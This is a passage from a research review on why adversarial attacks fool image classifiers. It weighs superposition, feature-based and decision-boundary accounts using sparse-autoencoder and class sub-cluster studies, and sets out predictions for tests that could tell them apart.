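Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image network, so researchers estimate superposition with a sparse autoencoder. This small network rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a much larger learned dictionary. Researchers then treat the dictionary's directions as the layer's features.

Gorton and Lewis's third experiment used networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet, with attack limits ranging from zero to large. For any given number of active features, the autoencoder rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that robust networks ignore fine detail, so their activations vary in simpler ways and are easier to rebuild. *Feature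 Superposition in Neural Networks* warns that such confounds remain untested. Gorton and Lewis also call the network a ResNet18 but describe layers with up to 2,048 channels, which fits a ResNet-50, so it is unclear which architecture they studied.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They count effective features as

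$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of all the activation in the autoencoder. Four equally active features count as four, but if their shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, they count as only about 2.6. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

In small networks with two classes, adversarial training increased the feature count, at most doubling it. With ten classes, it cut the count by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the count fell in early layers but rose sharply in deeper ones. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network adds features for robustness when it has spare capacity and drops them when the task is hard or the network is narrow. Gorton and Lewis's result fits this pattern, since ImageNet has a thousand classes. But if networks can become more robust while superposition increases, the number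 of features per neuron can't be the whole explanation. However, the count doesn't measure how much the features overlap, so interference may still have fallen.

Adversarial training may also reduce superposition by changing which features a network uses. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that it makes a network drop non-robust features, leaving fewer to fit into the same space. The dropped features had, on average, interfered with others more than the features the network kept. On this view, the feature and superposition accounts describe two parts of the same process.

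### Which features an attack adds or removes

Sparse autoencoders could show whether an attacked dog photograph keeps its dog features, but the results so far are mostly counts. In the last group of layers, Gorton and Lewis found an average of 126 active features for clean images and 351 after a PGD attack. The attack could have kept all 126 original features and added 225, or switched them all off and added 351. The counts fit both cases, but only in the first would the photograph keep its dog features as a trace of its true class.

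The rise may not come from interference either, because the autoencoder was trained on clean images and may need more features to represent unfamiliar activations. A one-step attack left the count almost unchanged, at 128.

In a preliminary study of CLIP's image encoder, Stevinson and colleagues compare how many features original and successfully attacked versions of ImageNet images share at each layer, using 10,000 pairs. They don't identify the shared features or relate them to the true class.

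In one check that does bear on the true class, they replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the rest of the network continue. Without this replacement, the network classified none of the attacked images correctly. With it, the network classified 11% correctly when the replacement was at the last layer they examined, and 1% or 2% at earlier layers. Random guessing among a thousand classes would score 0.1%, so the reconstruction probably still contained a trace of the true class for some images. But there is no label-only baseline, and small errors in the reconstruction may simply have pushed images back across a nearby decision boundary.

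Other recent work looks for features that attacks add. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) studies adversarial patches, a visible attack, on robot-control models. It finds a feature linked to the patch's presence and suppresses that feature when a probe detects the attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that adversarial text made for different language models activates overlapping sets of features. Neither study tracks which features of an image's true class disappear.

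### Faint features that belong to visible ones

Features can also be hard to separate because they respond to the same part of a picture. For example, a network might have one feature for a whole dog and another for the fine texture of its nose. Both respond to a real dog, but the first could be robust and the second easy to flip. In superposition, by contrast, unrelated features share directions inside the network.

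In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon tested whether non-robust features are related to visible ones in this way. They trained networks on relabelled adversarial images with random targets, so that they would learn mainly non-robust features. They then tested the networks on images rebuilt from an adversarially trained network's features, so that only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature responded to unrelated patterns, the networks should have done no better than chance.

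They scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 24% to 31% on nine-class ImageNet, where chance is 11%. Some of this accuracy could come from robust features that leaked into the training images, so Springer and colleagues repeated the test with a fixed rule for choosing targets, under which such a leak would lower the scores. The scores fell to 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 22% to 24% on ImageNet. The evidence for shared patterns is therefore much clearer on ImageNet.

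The rebuilt images may still have contained some non-robust features, though. Crawford and colleagues later found that an ordinary network could learn non-robust features from a similar dataset. The networks could have recognised faint dog patterns left in the rebuilt images, rather than visible parts of a dog. Even if they did, those patterns tend to appear alongside a visible dog.

If the two kinds of feature share patterns, an attack could reverse the nose texture and leave the feature for the whole dog largely intact. A decoder might then recover "dog" from what remains.

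### Fine structure inside a collapsed class

Superposition and shared patterns could each leave a trace of the true class, but neither guarantees that examples from different true classes form separate groups. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found such groups in unaltered images. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog", and trained a ResNet-18 on only the merged labels. The last-layer features collapsed into five clusters, as expected, but the two original classes still formed separate groups within each cluster.

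They checked that these groups were not just an artifact of the map. For each merged class, they reduced the features to two dimensions with t-SNE, split the points into two groups without using the original labels, and trained a linear classifier to predict the groups. After they matched each group to an original class, the classifier chose the correct class out of ten for over 93% of test images, about as well as an ordinarily trained ResNet-18. The separation was still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

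Collapse and sub-clusters can coexist because collapse only means that the scatter within a class is small relative to the distance between classes. Suppose two class means are 100 units apart, and one class contains two groups whose means are 1 unit apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. That class looks like a single point on a map of the whole dataset, but a cutoff halfway between the two groups assigns more than 99% of its images to the correct group.

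Something similar could happen after an attack. Dog and horse images altered to be classified as cats may all land near the cat mean, but if the network still processes them differently, they could form two separate groups within the small remaining scatter. Measuring only the distance to the cat mean would miss these groups.

The comparison has limits because Yang and colleagues trained their network to give airplanes and dogs the same label, while an attack makes a network that learned to separate dogs from cats label a dog "cat". An attack may also disturb the fine structure that survives ordinary training. The groups appeared in ResNets and DenseNets but not in VGG networks, so sub-clusters may depend on the network's design. Similarity between classes also matters, since in a network trained on broad CIFAR-100 categories, bicycles and motorcycles mixed together but stayed apart from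 buses and trains. Adversarial examples made from dogs and wolves might therefore be harder to separate than those made from dogs and trucks.

### What superposition predicts for the four tests

Neither superposition paper ran the four tests that could distinguish between the accounts, or trained a decoder to recover the true class of altered images. The predictions below are inferred from the mechanism.

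As an attack gets stronger, the reading of dog should fall to zero and then turn negative, as in the boundary account, but the changes to other features should grow. An attack from dog to cat changes different features than one from horse to cat, so these changes could reveal the true class even when the reading of dog is zero. A trace that gets stronger with the attack would favour superposition over the feature account, in which surviving dog features should leave a steady trace.

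All three accounts predict that a trace of the true class will remain when targets are random. Superposition also predicts, from the final layer's weights, which other logits should rise for each pair of true and target classes. Stevinson and colleagues' correlations support this in narrow layers, but they compare each altered image with its original. A decoder receives only the altered image, where the change could cancel out the difference between two true classes.

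The boundary account predicts that a probe trained on clean images, reading only the directions that leave the logits unchanged, will still classify the attacked image as "dog". Under the feature account, the probe could classify it as "cat" if the attack added real cat features in those directions. Superposition predicts interference from many unrelated features, so the probe should become less accurate, with its mistakes spread over many classes instead of concentrated on "cat".

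The accuracy of a new network trained on relabelled images should depend on whether it arranges its features like the attacked network. Suppose it learns from altered images of dogs labelled "cat" to associate stripes and shadow with cats. This helps it recognise a real cat only if its own cat direction also overlaps with stripes and shadow. Its accuracy should therefore rise with the share of attacks that transfer to it, and Ilyas and colleagues found this across five network designs.

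The feature account predicts the same link for photographs, but Stevinson and colleagues' artificial data could distinguish the two accounts. When the features appeared independently, few attacks transferred, so a new network should learn little from interference alone. But the efficient attack also adds some real evidence for the target class, and under the feature account, the new network should learn from that evidence.
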